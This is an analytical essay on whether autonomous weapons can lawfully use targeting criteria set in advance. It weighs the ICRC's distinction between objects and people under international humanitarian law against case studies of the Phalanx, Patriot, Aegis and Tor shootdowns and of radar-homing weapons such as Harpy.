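# Autonomous weapons aimed at objects and at people: when can targeting criteria be set in advance?

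## The argument, and the law it rests on

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Many warships carry guns that fire by themselves at incoming missiles, and some missiles search for radar transmitters. Landmines, which go off when something presses on them, work in a similar but much cruder way. For about the past ten years, governments have been discussing what rules should apply to autonomous weapons, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms.

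Many of the lawyers, engineers and campaigners in that discussion distinguish between objects and people. A warship or a missile is military whatever it is doing, so a description written in advance can be a sufficient basis for attacking it. Whether a soldier may lawfully shoot a person depends on facts about that person at that moment, and on this view no description written in advance can cover those facts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and works to protect people caught up in war, sets out this position carefully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a paper it published in October 2025 and reissued with small changes in March 2026.

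### From activation to strike

Someone must first write a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing the weapon should strike, in terms a sensor can measure, such as shape, heat pattern, speed and heading, weight, sound or radar signal. The user then picks an area and a period and activates the weapon, after which it needs no further human decision to strike. Its sensors take readings of whatever is nearby, a mechanism compares the readings with the profile, and a match triggers the strike. The mechanism can be a machine-learning program, but it can also be a pressure plate, which uses no artificial intelligence.

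The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves toward a target a person has already picked, and software that helps people choose targets.

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon usually doesn't know what it will strike, where or when, as a gunner firing at a truck does. This is mostly tolerable in present practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use these weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, for the most part where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can step in. Mines are a long-standing exception. The ICRC is worried about a shift toward loitering munitions (which circle over an area until something matches their targeting criteria), swarms, and a wider range of targets.

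International humanitarian law, which governs fighting in armed conflicts, places its duties on human beings. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they cannot pass that determination to a machine. But lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon takes place. In the ICRC's view, each strike is a separate attack that begins at activation, however much later the weapon fires. This is mainly because activation is the last point at which a human judgement is certain to happen. A supervising operator may get a later chance to call off a strike, but the definition of an autonomous weapon does not guarantee one. There is also a precedent in a 1996 CCW protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

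A commander who activates a weapon over a valley for six hours must therefore satisfy herself beforehand that every strike it might make in that time would be lawful, whatever triggers it. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee, such as refugees coming down the road in the fourth hour. She can do this only if tight limits on the type of target, the area and the duration leave few outcomes to think through.

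*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article defending autonomous weapons, argues for a looser reading. One of its examples is an anti-tank weapon used in an area that also contains heavy construction vehicles, some of which will match the target profile. The article argues that the attack may still be lawful if destroying the tanks matters enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the expected civilian losses are not excessive. The ICRC considers almost the same case, a weapon set to strike military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it too, and calls it an indiscriminate attack.

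The two sides differ over how to count a mistaken strike. If it is a side effect of attacking the tanks, the commander can weigh it against the military gain, as she would weigh the lives of cleaners inside an enemy headquarters, but if it is an attack on a bulldozer, there is nothing to weigh. The side-effect reading is somewhat persuasive for a weapon that a commander sends against one known building, which is the article's main example. It is much less persuasive for a weapon that searches for its own targets, because only the profile determines what that weapon strikes, and the bulldozer fits the profile.

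### Which objects an attacker may strike

Distinction is the rule that parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The basic rule is set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. States that have not joined the treaty cannot opt out of the rule, which the International Court of Justice described in 1996 as "intransgressible" customary law.

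Article 52(2) of the same treaty contains the definition of a military objective, which for objects is a test in two parts:

- Contribution: the object must, by its nature, location, purpose or use, contribute effectively to military action.
- Advantage: destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

An object that passes only one part is a civilian object. The law does not separately describe civilian objects. As Marco Sassòli and Lindsey Cameron point out in a chapter on air warfare, the term covers everything that is not a military objective, which is the overwhelming majority of things.

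The four routes to an effective contribution differ a good deal in how long they last. Most of the examples in the table come from the International Law Association's study group report, *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), and from Yoram Dinstein's *Legitimate Military Objectives Under the Current Jus in Bello* (2002).

| Route | What it refers to | Example | What could change before a strike |
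|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | The object's inherent character | A military aircraft, even in its hangar | Usually little |
| Location | A site that matters to operations | A hill that one side must hold or deny to the enemy | The front moves |
| Purpose | The enemy's intended future use | A merchant ship that a government has decided to requisition for troops | The enemy drops the plan |
| Use | The object's present function | A church steeple with snipers in it | The snipers leave |

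An object is military by nature when its inherent character is military. *Chapter 4* of the Government of Canada's guidance on the law of armed conflict, which covers objects, lists weapons, equipment, vehicles and bases in this category.

Purpose is especially hard to capture in a pre-set description. The International Law Association group held that evidence of the enemy's intentions must concern a specific object, not a class of objects. It gives the example of the Falklands war of 1982, when the British government used merchant ships to carry troops. A general order entitling the government to requisition merchant ships would not have made them all targets. An attacker would have had to know which ships the government was going to take, and a target profile cannot identify them because it describes only a class.

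Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt about the status of an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school, must presume that it is civilian, but this presumption does not cover a tank.

### Which people an attacker may strike

Members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains, are combatants and may be attacked. Fighters who belong to an organised non-state armed group may also be attacked, though lawyers disagree about what makes someone a member. Everyone else is a civilian and may not be attacked except while taking a direct part in hostilities. Laying an explosive device or phoning in targets for a mortar crew can count as direct participation, but sympathising with one side does not.

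Combatants regain protection from attack when they are hors de combat, or out of the fight. Under Article 41 of the Protocol, this applies when they are in the enemy's hands, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. In each case they must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. The rule protects anyone the attacker should, in the circumstances, recognise as out of the fight, even if the attacker does not. How well a machine could recognise surrender is a separate technical question.

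Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to presume that he or she is one. This presumption is broader than the one for objects, because it does not depend on the person belonging to a normally civilian type. Maya Brehm, writing in 2019 for the British weapons-policy organisation Article 36, described how autonomous weapons could weaken this presumption. If commanders make such weapons safe by clearing everyone out of a zone, people still inside may have to show that they are not targets, when the burden should be on the attacker.

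Two further duties apply even when the target is lawful. An attack is illegal if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, which include checking the target beforehand and calling off any attack that turns out to be unlawful. The harm is hard to estimate if the user doesn't know where the strike will fall. This is as much a problem when the target is a radar as when it is a soldier, which is one reason the ICRC wants limits on place and time as well as on the type of target.

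### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the ICRC's argument runs as follows:

1. A user who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object or person will match the target profile, or when or where.
2. Human beings must judge whether each attack is lawful. Since the weapon needs no human decision after activation, the user must judge every possible strike before that point.
3. The user can do this only for targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike.
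4. Objects that are military by nature largely meet this condition. Their contribution to military action varies little, and they are easier than other targets to tell apart from civilian things.
5. Objects that are military through location, purpose or use do not meet it, because their status comes and goes with circumstances.
6. People do not meet it either. Their status depends on conduct, intention and physical condition, which can change within seconds and which no general profile captures.
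7. So criteria set in advance can be lawful for objects that are military by nature, and for people they cannot, or hardly ever.

On this basis, the ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to strike people directly, and to limit all others to striking objects that are military by nature.

The paper's example for objects is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while it carries them. At other times it does not contribute to the fighting, and destroying it would probably bring no military advantage. If a user activates a weapon in the morning, when such vehicles are full of troops, the weapon may strike an empty one in the afternoon. It may also strike a truck of the same shape carrying a family trying to escape.

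The example for people is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may shoot him while he is doing it. If he wants them for personal gain, he is only a thief, and nobody may attack him under the law of war, even though the two thefts could look the same on camera.

The ICRC presents both examples under the heading of stability, but they illustrate different problems. The vehicle's status changes over time. The thief's status may not change between activation and strike, but it depends on a motive that no sensor can measure. The two problems interact, because even a status that changes every minute would do no harm if the profile could follow the changes. A match at the time of the strike would then still mean a lawful target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* proposes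 this approach for wars against fighters without uniforms. A machine could hold fire until it detects someone aiming a weapon at friendly troops, at which point that person is almost certainly participating in hostilities. The user would have judged in advance that anyone doing this is a lawful target.

So the premise about stability depends heavily on a further claim, that sensors cannot detect most of the facts that determine a person's status. The ICRC makes this claim, holding that judgements about status, conduct, intent and causality are qualitative and that programmers cannot turn them into numbers. This is clearly right for the thief, but it seems too strong for a man firing a machine gun, at least until he is hit or throws the gun away.

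The ICRC also hedges more than its proposed rules might suggest. It describes objects that are military by nature as a "lower risk", and it finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. These are estimates of how often things would go wrong, and evidence from actual weapons can raise or lower them.

### Soldiers are targets because of membership

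The premise about people fits civilians well but regular soldiers badly. The 2016 text of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), since revised, states the usual rule that belonging to the armed forces makes a person liable to attack, whatever he or she is doing. Soldiers queuing for a meal, playing sport or sleeping are lawful targets. The reasoning is that an attacker may impute the organisation's hostile intent to each of its members, and that an army can give any of them a combat role at any time.

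American forces apply this rule through a decision made in advance. A senior official declares an enemy force hostile, and troops may then attack its members without waiting for a hostile act. The manual reproduces part of a card that the 101st Airborne Division issued for Iraq in 2003, with model situations and responses. In one, an unarmed enemy soldier sees you and only stares, and the response is to shoot. For uniformed opponents, this is already something like a target profile for people, written beforehand by someone who will not be there, although a person still looks at the target before firing.

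Dinstein goes further and lists individual members of the armed forces, whether stationed or mobile, as military objectives by nature, alongside staging areas and weapon systems. He therefore includes people as well as objects in the category that the ICRC relies on. Article 36 records that lawyers still dispute whether attackers may kill a soldier who is not hors de combat at any time, or must sometimes capture him instead, but both sides accept that he remains a soldier while asleep.

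A uniformed soldier may well stay in the armed forces for the whole war, which makes that status more durable than a requisitioned truck's and perhaps as durable as a tank's. Machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, and where both sides wear distinctive dress, this is most of what is needed to tell soldiers from civilians. But a uniform alone doesn't make someone a lawful target, because medical staff and chaplains also belong to the armed forces and are generally protected from attack.

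The objection still has considerable force because of the hors de combat rule, which protects soldiers who are out of the fight. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds, for example when a wound incapacitates them. Battles routinely leave people wounded, and a weapon that fires more than once will wound some of them itself. The ICRC warns that anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise and spare such people, especially in swarms or in large numbers, would keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight. Depending on the circumstances, that could amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so as to leave no survivors. The case against aiming these weapons at regular troops therefore rests on this exception, which can suddenly apply to soldiers whose status is otherwise stable, and much less on the general claim that a person's status depends on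 conduct.

The ICRC's premise is strong, however, for armed groups without uniforms. The US Department of Defense lists signs that a person belongs to such a group: taking orders from its leaders, entering its safe houses, travelling by its secret routes, and fighting for it often enough. It also lists signs that a person has left, such as joining a reconciliation programme. Nearly all of these are facts about someone's history and relationships, which an intelligence officer might establish over months. A sensor can detect that a man has a rifle, but that is weak evidence that he belongs to the group, particularly in a country where civilians carry rifles for protection.

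### How much "military by nature" settles

The argument assumes that objects that are military by nature have a stable status. Whether they do depends on what the military-advantage part of the test adds for these objects, and legal authorities disagree about that.

Dinstein thinks it adds nothing. In his view, an object with an inherent attribute that contributes to military action is automatically a legitimate target in wartime. He regards even deserted barracks as a military objective. He also quotes with approval a textbook's claim that one cannot imagine an object that helps one side's military action but whose destruction would be of no use to the other.

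The International Law Association group did imagine a case in which an object contributes to military action but destroying it arguably brings no military advantage. Internet cables and routers carry military traffic, but if an attacker destroys a cable, the data take another path. The group concluded that the two parts of the test are separate and that an attacker must check both case by case, rather than rely on sweeping classifications made in advance. Its members disagreed about objects that are military by nature. Some thought that the advantage might follow almost automatically, and others did not accept even that. The group did agree that an object can lose its military nature. Its example was again a deserted barracks, this time with refugees living in it, which would remain a military objective only if its location or the enemy's plans for it made it one.

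This disagreement matters for the ICRC's argument. The ICRC says that the contribution tanks, radars and warships make to military action varies less than that of other objects, but it does not argue that the advantage of destroying them varies as little. Elsewhere in the same paper, it insists that an object is no longer a military objective once its destruction stops offering a definite advantage. If Dinstein is right, the ICRC needs no separate argument about advantage. If the stricter members of the study group are right, a user who sends a weapon to look for tanks has to be satisfied that destroying any tank it might find, at any time while it is active, would still bring a definite advantage. This is easy to judge for a missile on its way to a ship. It is harder for a tank that its crew abandoned weeks ago, and a weapon that stays active for days is more likely to meet one than a weapon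 that stays active for minutes. The gap in the ICRC's argument is real but probably small, at least for short activations, since even the study group thought that few objects contribute to military action without offering an advantage.

Lawyers also disagree about which objects are military by nature. In 2009 a group of experts convened at Harvard University produced a manual on air and missile warfare. Most of them divided these objects into those that are military by nature at all times, such as military aircraft and warships, and those that become so only in certain circumstances, such as factories, railway lines, bridges and power stations. The ICRC objected that an inherent characteristic cannot be temporary. The International Law Association group unanimously agreed that the law contains no such temporary class and that "use" already covers these cases. Dinstein's list, by contrast,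 includes main railway lines, motorways, navigable rivers and power plants serving the military, whatever the circumstances. A rule confining autonomous weapons to objects military by nature would be strict under the ICRC's reading of the phrase but would allow far more targets under Dinstein's.

### Four questions to ask of a weapon

Whether a particular use of an autonomous weapon is acceptable depends partly on whether it targets an object or a person. Four questions cover the other factors.

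1. **Does the target's legal status hold until the strike?** This is the ICRC's condition of stable classification. The answer depends on the kind of target and on how long the weapon stays active, and for objects it has to cover the advantage of destroying them as well as their contribution to the fighting.

2. **Can the sensor tell lawful from protected targets?** A status can be perfectly stable and still invisible to the weapon. An enemy submarine and a merchant ship differ in sound, shape and movement. An army's utility truck and a refugee's may not differ at all.

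3. **Who is harmed by an error?** Error rates alone do not settle how bad a weapon's mistakes are. A false match may waste a missile on a decoy, or it may kill a family in a truck. And a weapon that only ever looks for objects can kill people, since vehicles, ships and aircraft usually have someone inside.

4. **Is anyone wronged even without an error?** Suppose that the weapon works as intended and the person it kills is a lawful target. Some critics hold that killing a human being on a pre-set description is an offence against human dignity all the same. If they are right, better sensors would not remove the objection, and the legal argument from stable classification would not be the main reason for treating people differently from objects.

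## Air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles

Few people object to autonomous weapons that shoot down missiles. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report on growing autonomy in weapons by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, accepts that these defences have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences.

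If targeting criteria set in advance are ever good enough, they should be for shooting down incoming missiles. But air defence crews have shot down friendly jets and passenger airliners, and in some of those cases the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile.

### How the Phalanx chooses a target

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships have carried since 1980. It is a ship's last defence against anything that gets past the longer-range weapons. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes two modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and a sailor fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer performs every step, including firing, though an operator can override it.

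The automatic sequence has five steps. The distances come from NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

1. **Search.** A rotating radar picks up an object about 10 nautical miles away, and the computer starts a track, which is a running record of where the object is and how it is moving.
2. **Threat evaluation.** The computer discards the track unless the object is getting closer, could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and is flying at a speed between a set minimum and maximum. It then ranks whatever is left.
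3. **Tracking.** At about 5 miles, a second radar locks on to the most urgent threat.
4. **Firing.** At about 2 miles, the gun opens fire, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute in recent versions. The radar follows the stream of bullets as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim until the two meet.
5. **Kill assessment.** The gun keeps firing until the target disappears from the radar, or until its speed and direction change abruptly because it is breaking up. The computer then moves on to the next threat.

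A cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound covers those 10 miles in about a minute and the last 2 in about 12 seconds. At twice the speed of sound, those times fall to 27 and 5 seconds.

The three checks in the threat evaluation describe any fast object that could hit the ship, not missiles specifically. The Phalanx also does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded signal. The profile works because very few harmless things fly fast and straight at a warship, so it depends on the surroundings as much as on the target.

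The Phalanx gun can also fire at crewed targets. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file lists high-speed aircraft alongside anti-ship missiles, and the current version can also fire at helicopters and small fast boats. The argument for treating missile defence as the easy case therefore covers only some of the Phalanx's targets.

### Why a missile in flight is the easy case

An anti-ship missile heading for a ship clearly meets both parts of the test for a military objective. It contributes to military action because it is an attack, and destroying it gives a military advantage by protecting the ship. It has no civilian use, cannot surrender, and has nobody inside. The dispute over whether an attacker must check separately for an advantage hardly matters here, because the advantage is obvious as long as the missile can still hit something.

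A target can still match the profile after it has stopped being a threat. During a 1989 exercise off the US East Coast, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, drew on weapons like this to propose a general rule that machines should target machines and people should target people. He cited the Phalanx as one precedent, describing it as a weapon that targets "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer".

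However, the argument applies fully only to the arrow, a missile in flight, because nobody is on board. The bow might be a ship or an aircraft, which usually has a crew, and Canning accepts that people may die when a machine destroys it.

The other half of the case is speed. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, reports that several short-range systems take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, and casts doubt on whether an operator can deliberate in that time. Active protection systems, which armoured vehicles use to knock out incoming rockets and missiles, are faster still. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, too short for a person to approve the shot, the system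 could stop one launched from 10 metres.

Proposals for more human control tend to allow air defences to fire automatically. In April 2026 ARI, an American policy group, asked Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but exempted time-critical defences.

Lack of time doesn't make an unlawful strike lawful, but operators can judge every strike on a missile before they activate the weapon, because so little is left to judge afterwards. Leaving the weapon off is also dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. In January 2024 the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship.

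### Two aircraft that a Patriot battery took for missiles

The Patriot is a ground-based American system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Its software classifies each object it tracks, for example as an aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile, and shows it to the operators as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, once they have set the system to "ready", it can fire by itself unless they stop it.

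Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. He adds that both can quickly return to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. *Meaning-less Human Control* gives a more sceptical account, because Patriot operators have only a few seconds to use their veto.

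In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

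The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors, and several of them concern what someone had set up beforehand:

- The programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile drew on the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
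- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, and it has nothing to do with the weapon firing by itself.
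- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder and concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules, according to the American military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two inquiries largely agree on the facts, but the British one seems to have the better explanation. The transponder failure was fatal only because the criteria counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. As SIPRI points out, IFF can positively identify only friends. A missing reply could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken radio.

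The board made twelve recommendations. Those in the published summary include researching how the Tornado's IFF fails, coordinating the use of airspace more closely, and following up on what American forces did about their own report. The head of the RAF's Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the cockpit show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. None of these recommendations directly narrows the Patriot's criteria, which were for the Americans to change.

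On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Meaning-less Human Control* names misclassified tracks as a major factor in both shootdowns. A human was again involved. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case as a misclassification that killed the pilot "upon approval to fire". A reporter who travelled with Patriot units that spring described screens that showed ballistic missiles where there was nothing, and others that showed American aircraft as missiles.

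These two were among only 11 targets that the Patriot fired on in that campaign, a rate of 18 per cent that the US Army called "unacceptable". Afterwards, Patriot crews had to get authorisation from the Air Force before each engagement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that this took the system "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Requiring a second human opinion was the obvious remedy for a bad profile, but it removed most of the reason for having the weapon.

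### When people make the decision

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a ship's radars, computers and missiles. Aegis has a setting called Auto-Special that, according to Canning, can run an engagement "hands-off", from detecting a target to assessing whether it was destroyed. But the US Navy reserves full automation for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and in this case the captain decided to fire, four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

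The captain's crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter heading straight for the ship. They also told him that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, although the Aegis display showed it climbing. A change of track number probably caused some of this confusion. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know this, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending plane.

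The crew had reason to expect an attack. After the Stark was attacked the year before, the Navy had loosened its rules so that captains could fire sooner. The Pentagon's investigation concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, that the system could not determine aircraft types, and that stress had probably played a significant part.

Work concludes that the officers had too much to process, and that better automation might have prevented the disaster. This is plausible for the altitude, which the computer had right. But the crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which didn't have Aegis, were looking at the same radar data, and their captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. The crew with less automation therefore reached the right answer, and automatic renumbering may have helped to mislead the officers using Aegis.

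The shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020 more closely resembles the Patriot cases, because here too an aircraft was mistaken for a missile. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. The crew of a Tor-M1, a short-range Russian-made system, fired two missiles at the airliner after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the air defence network had repeatedly warned the crew of incoming cruise missiles and that the operator mistook the airliner for one. The operator tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

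Nobody has established publicly whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. *Meaning-less Human Control* says it was probably manual, since an airliner and a cruise missile fly so differently that the software would not have confused them. If so, the pre-set criteria were better than the operator's judgement. But the study also quotes a description of the Tor's automatic mode in which the system targets everything that its friend-or-foe radar does not identify as friendly. In that mode, it might well have fired at the airliner too. Without knowing exactly which criteria were loaded, it is hard to say whether automation would have saved the passengers.

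Crews can also lack information about what else is flying, a problem that has little to do with who decides to fire. Neither the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado nor the Tor crew had a full picture of the airspace. Nor did the crew of the Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, with 298 people on board, in July 2014. The launcher was operating alone, probably without access to civilian air traffic data. In all three cases, the most useful information was about other air traffic, and the weapon's own radar could not supply it.

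### Right about the class, wrong about the object

People gave the order to fire at the Tornado and Flight 655, so the best example of an error by a weapon in automatic mode is an incident involving the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to decoy missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx locked on to the cloud and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, about three miles away. No one was injured.

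NavWeaps places this incident during a real Iraqi missile attack. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a second alert later that day, which began when the crew of a British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile and issued a warning. If TWZ is right, there was no missile nearby.

None of these errors involved a target whose legal status changed after activation. An anti-radiation missile is always military by nature, and the error in the Tornado case was mistaking an aircraft for one. The ICRC's condition of stable classification applies to the class named in the target profile. Whether a detected object belongs to that class is a separate question, which depends on how the profile is written, what the sensor can measure and what else is in the area.

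The ICRC's premise that such objects are easier to distinguish from civilian ones is largely true for missiles over open sea. It is much less true near an airport, and Flight 655 had just taken off from one that both civilian and military aircraft used.

Tightening the profile helps only up to a point, because a narrow profile misses some real missiles, such as one that flies a little slower than expected or arrives from an unusual angle. The people who set the limits are also likely to favour a broad profile, because they or their comrades may die if a missile gets through, as the sailors on the Stark did, while the people killed when a profile is too broad are usually others. This is a fairly strong reason not to leave the width of a profile entirely to the people the weapon protects.

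The Patriot shootdowns of friendly jets are relevant to distinction because criteria loose enough to match a Tornado returning to base could also match a civilian aircraft. The shootdowns were not themselves failures of distinction in the usual sense, since a friendly jet is not a civilian object.

Controlling the surroundings seems to work. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, describes how American forces use C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. A commander switches it on for limited periods. Its computer constantly receives updated flight paths for civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out zones in which it may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. A speaker at the meeting said that no collateral damage had been reported in 11 years. That is one speaker's account, but it fits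 the other evidence, since the system has the information that the Patriot, Tor and Buk crews lacked. Another speaker noted that Iron Dome, an Israeli system with a similar job, had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats.

Missile defence does very well on two of the four test questions and less well on the other two. A missile's legal status does not change before the strike, except in unusual cases such as a drone that is already falling. The sensor measures speed and course, which usually distinguish a missile from other objects but cannot confirm that the object is one. How reliably they identify a missile depends heavily on what else is flying nearby. An error may waste ammunition on a cloud of chaff, or it may kill everyone on an airliner. When the weapon works as intended against an uncrewed missile, it is not meant to kill anyone, so the objection from human dignity does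 not apply.

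## Weapons that home on radar signals

A working radar transmits radio waves, which anyone with a suitable receiver can trace to their source. Armed forces have used this for decades to attack air defences. The American AGM-88 HARM is a high-speed anti-radiation missile that aircraft fire at radars. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft carrying a warhead, searches for radars by itself.

The ICRC lists military radars among the objects that are military by nature. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* uses anti-radiation missiles to illustrate its view that, when the target is equipment, distinction mostly means recognising objects. But these missiles seem harder to defend than a gun that shoots down missiles, because a radar usually has a crew and may stand next to people not involved in the fighting.

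### From signal to strike

Each type of radar has a characteristic frequency and pulse pattern. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies keep a library of these signatures, according to The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel's Anti-Radiation Missile...*, and collect them by methods ranging from espionage to spy-plane flights. Aircraft that hunt air defences carry a copy of the library, which the military updates regularly.

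With a HARM, the aircraft's crew normally detects a radar, identifies it from the library and fires, and the missile then homes on the signal. Used this way, it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system, because it only steers itself to a target that a person has picked. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* counts anti-radiation missiles as autonomous anyway. The missile's own receiver does end up selecting the target if the crew fires before identifying a particular radar, or if the missile switches to a different radar in flight, as HARMs have done.

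*HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls Harpy "fully autonomous". The user launches it from land or from a ship with a set of radar signatures in its memory, an area to search and a time limit. It circles over the area, scanning a wide range of frequencies. When a signal matches one of the signatures, Harpy dives steeply onto the transmitter and explodes.

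On its website, IAI adds that users can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. This is useful against air-defence crews who move often and transmit only briefly. It also worries the ICRC, because a user who doesn't know where the radar is can't know what is near it.

Some related weapons let a person check the target. The Harop can attack by itself or under remote control, according to the ICRC's 2016 meeting report. Lappin describes a smaller weapon that combines radar homing with a camera and a human operator in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

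### What a match proves

A match is good evidence that a radar of a certain type is transmitting from a certain place. It doesn't show who owns the radar, what the operators are using it for, or who is near it.

A radar's signal isn't always enough to identify its type. The War Zone reports that in 1991 several kinds of anti-aircraft gun radar had such similar signatures that American forces grouped many of them under one general heading. An enemy can also imitate a signal with a decoy transmitter. The ICRC therefore holds that users must understand how their weapon reacts to spoofing, or false signals intended to fool it.

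How useful a match is depends on what else in the area transmits in the same way. If only the enemy has that type of radar, the user can also tell from the signal who owns it. If both sides have it, or if civilians do, the user needs other information to identify the owner.

### Which radars are military by nature

The ICRC refers to "military radars", and the word "military" matters because airports, weather services and fishing boats also have radars. The two-part test for a military objective gives roughly the following results for the main kinds of radar.

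| Radar | Ordinary job | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence fire control | Tracks an aircraft so that a gun or missile can hit it | Military by nature |
| Air traffic control | Shows controllers where aircraft are | Civilian, unless armed forces also use it for military action |
| Weather | Detects rain and storms | Civilian, with military use possible but harder to show |
| Coastal | Tracks ships near the shore | Depends on whether it serves a missile battery or a coastguard |
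| Ship navigation | Helps a crew avoid collisions | Depends on whether the ship is military or civilian |

Fire-control radars fit the ICRC's argument very well. Such a radar is part of a weapon, has no ordinary civilian use, and emits a signal that differs from those of weather and air traffic control radars. Navigation radars fit the argument badly because warships often carry the same commercial sets as merchant ships. A weapon programmed to target the signal from one of these sets could not distinguish between the two kinds of ship.

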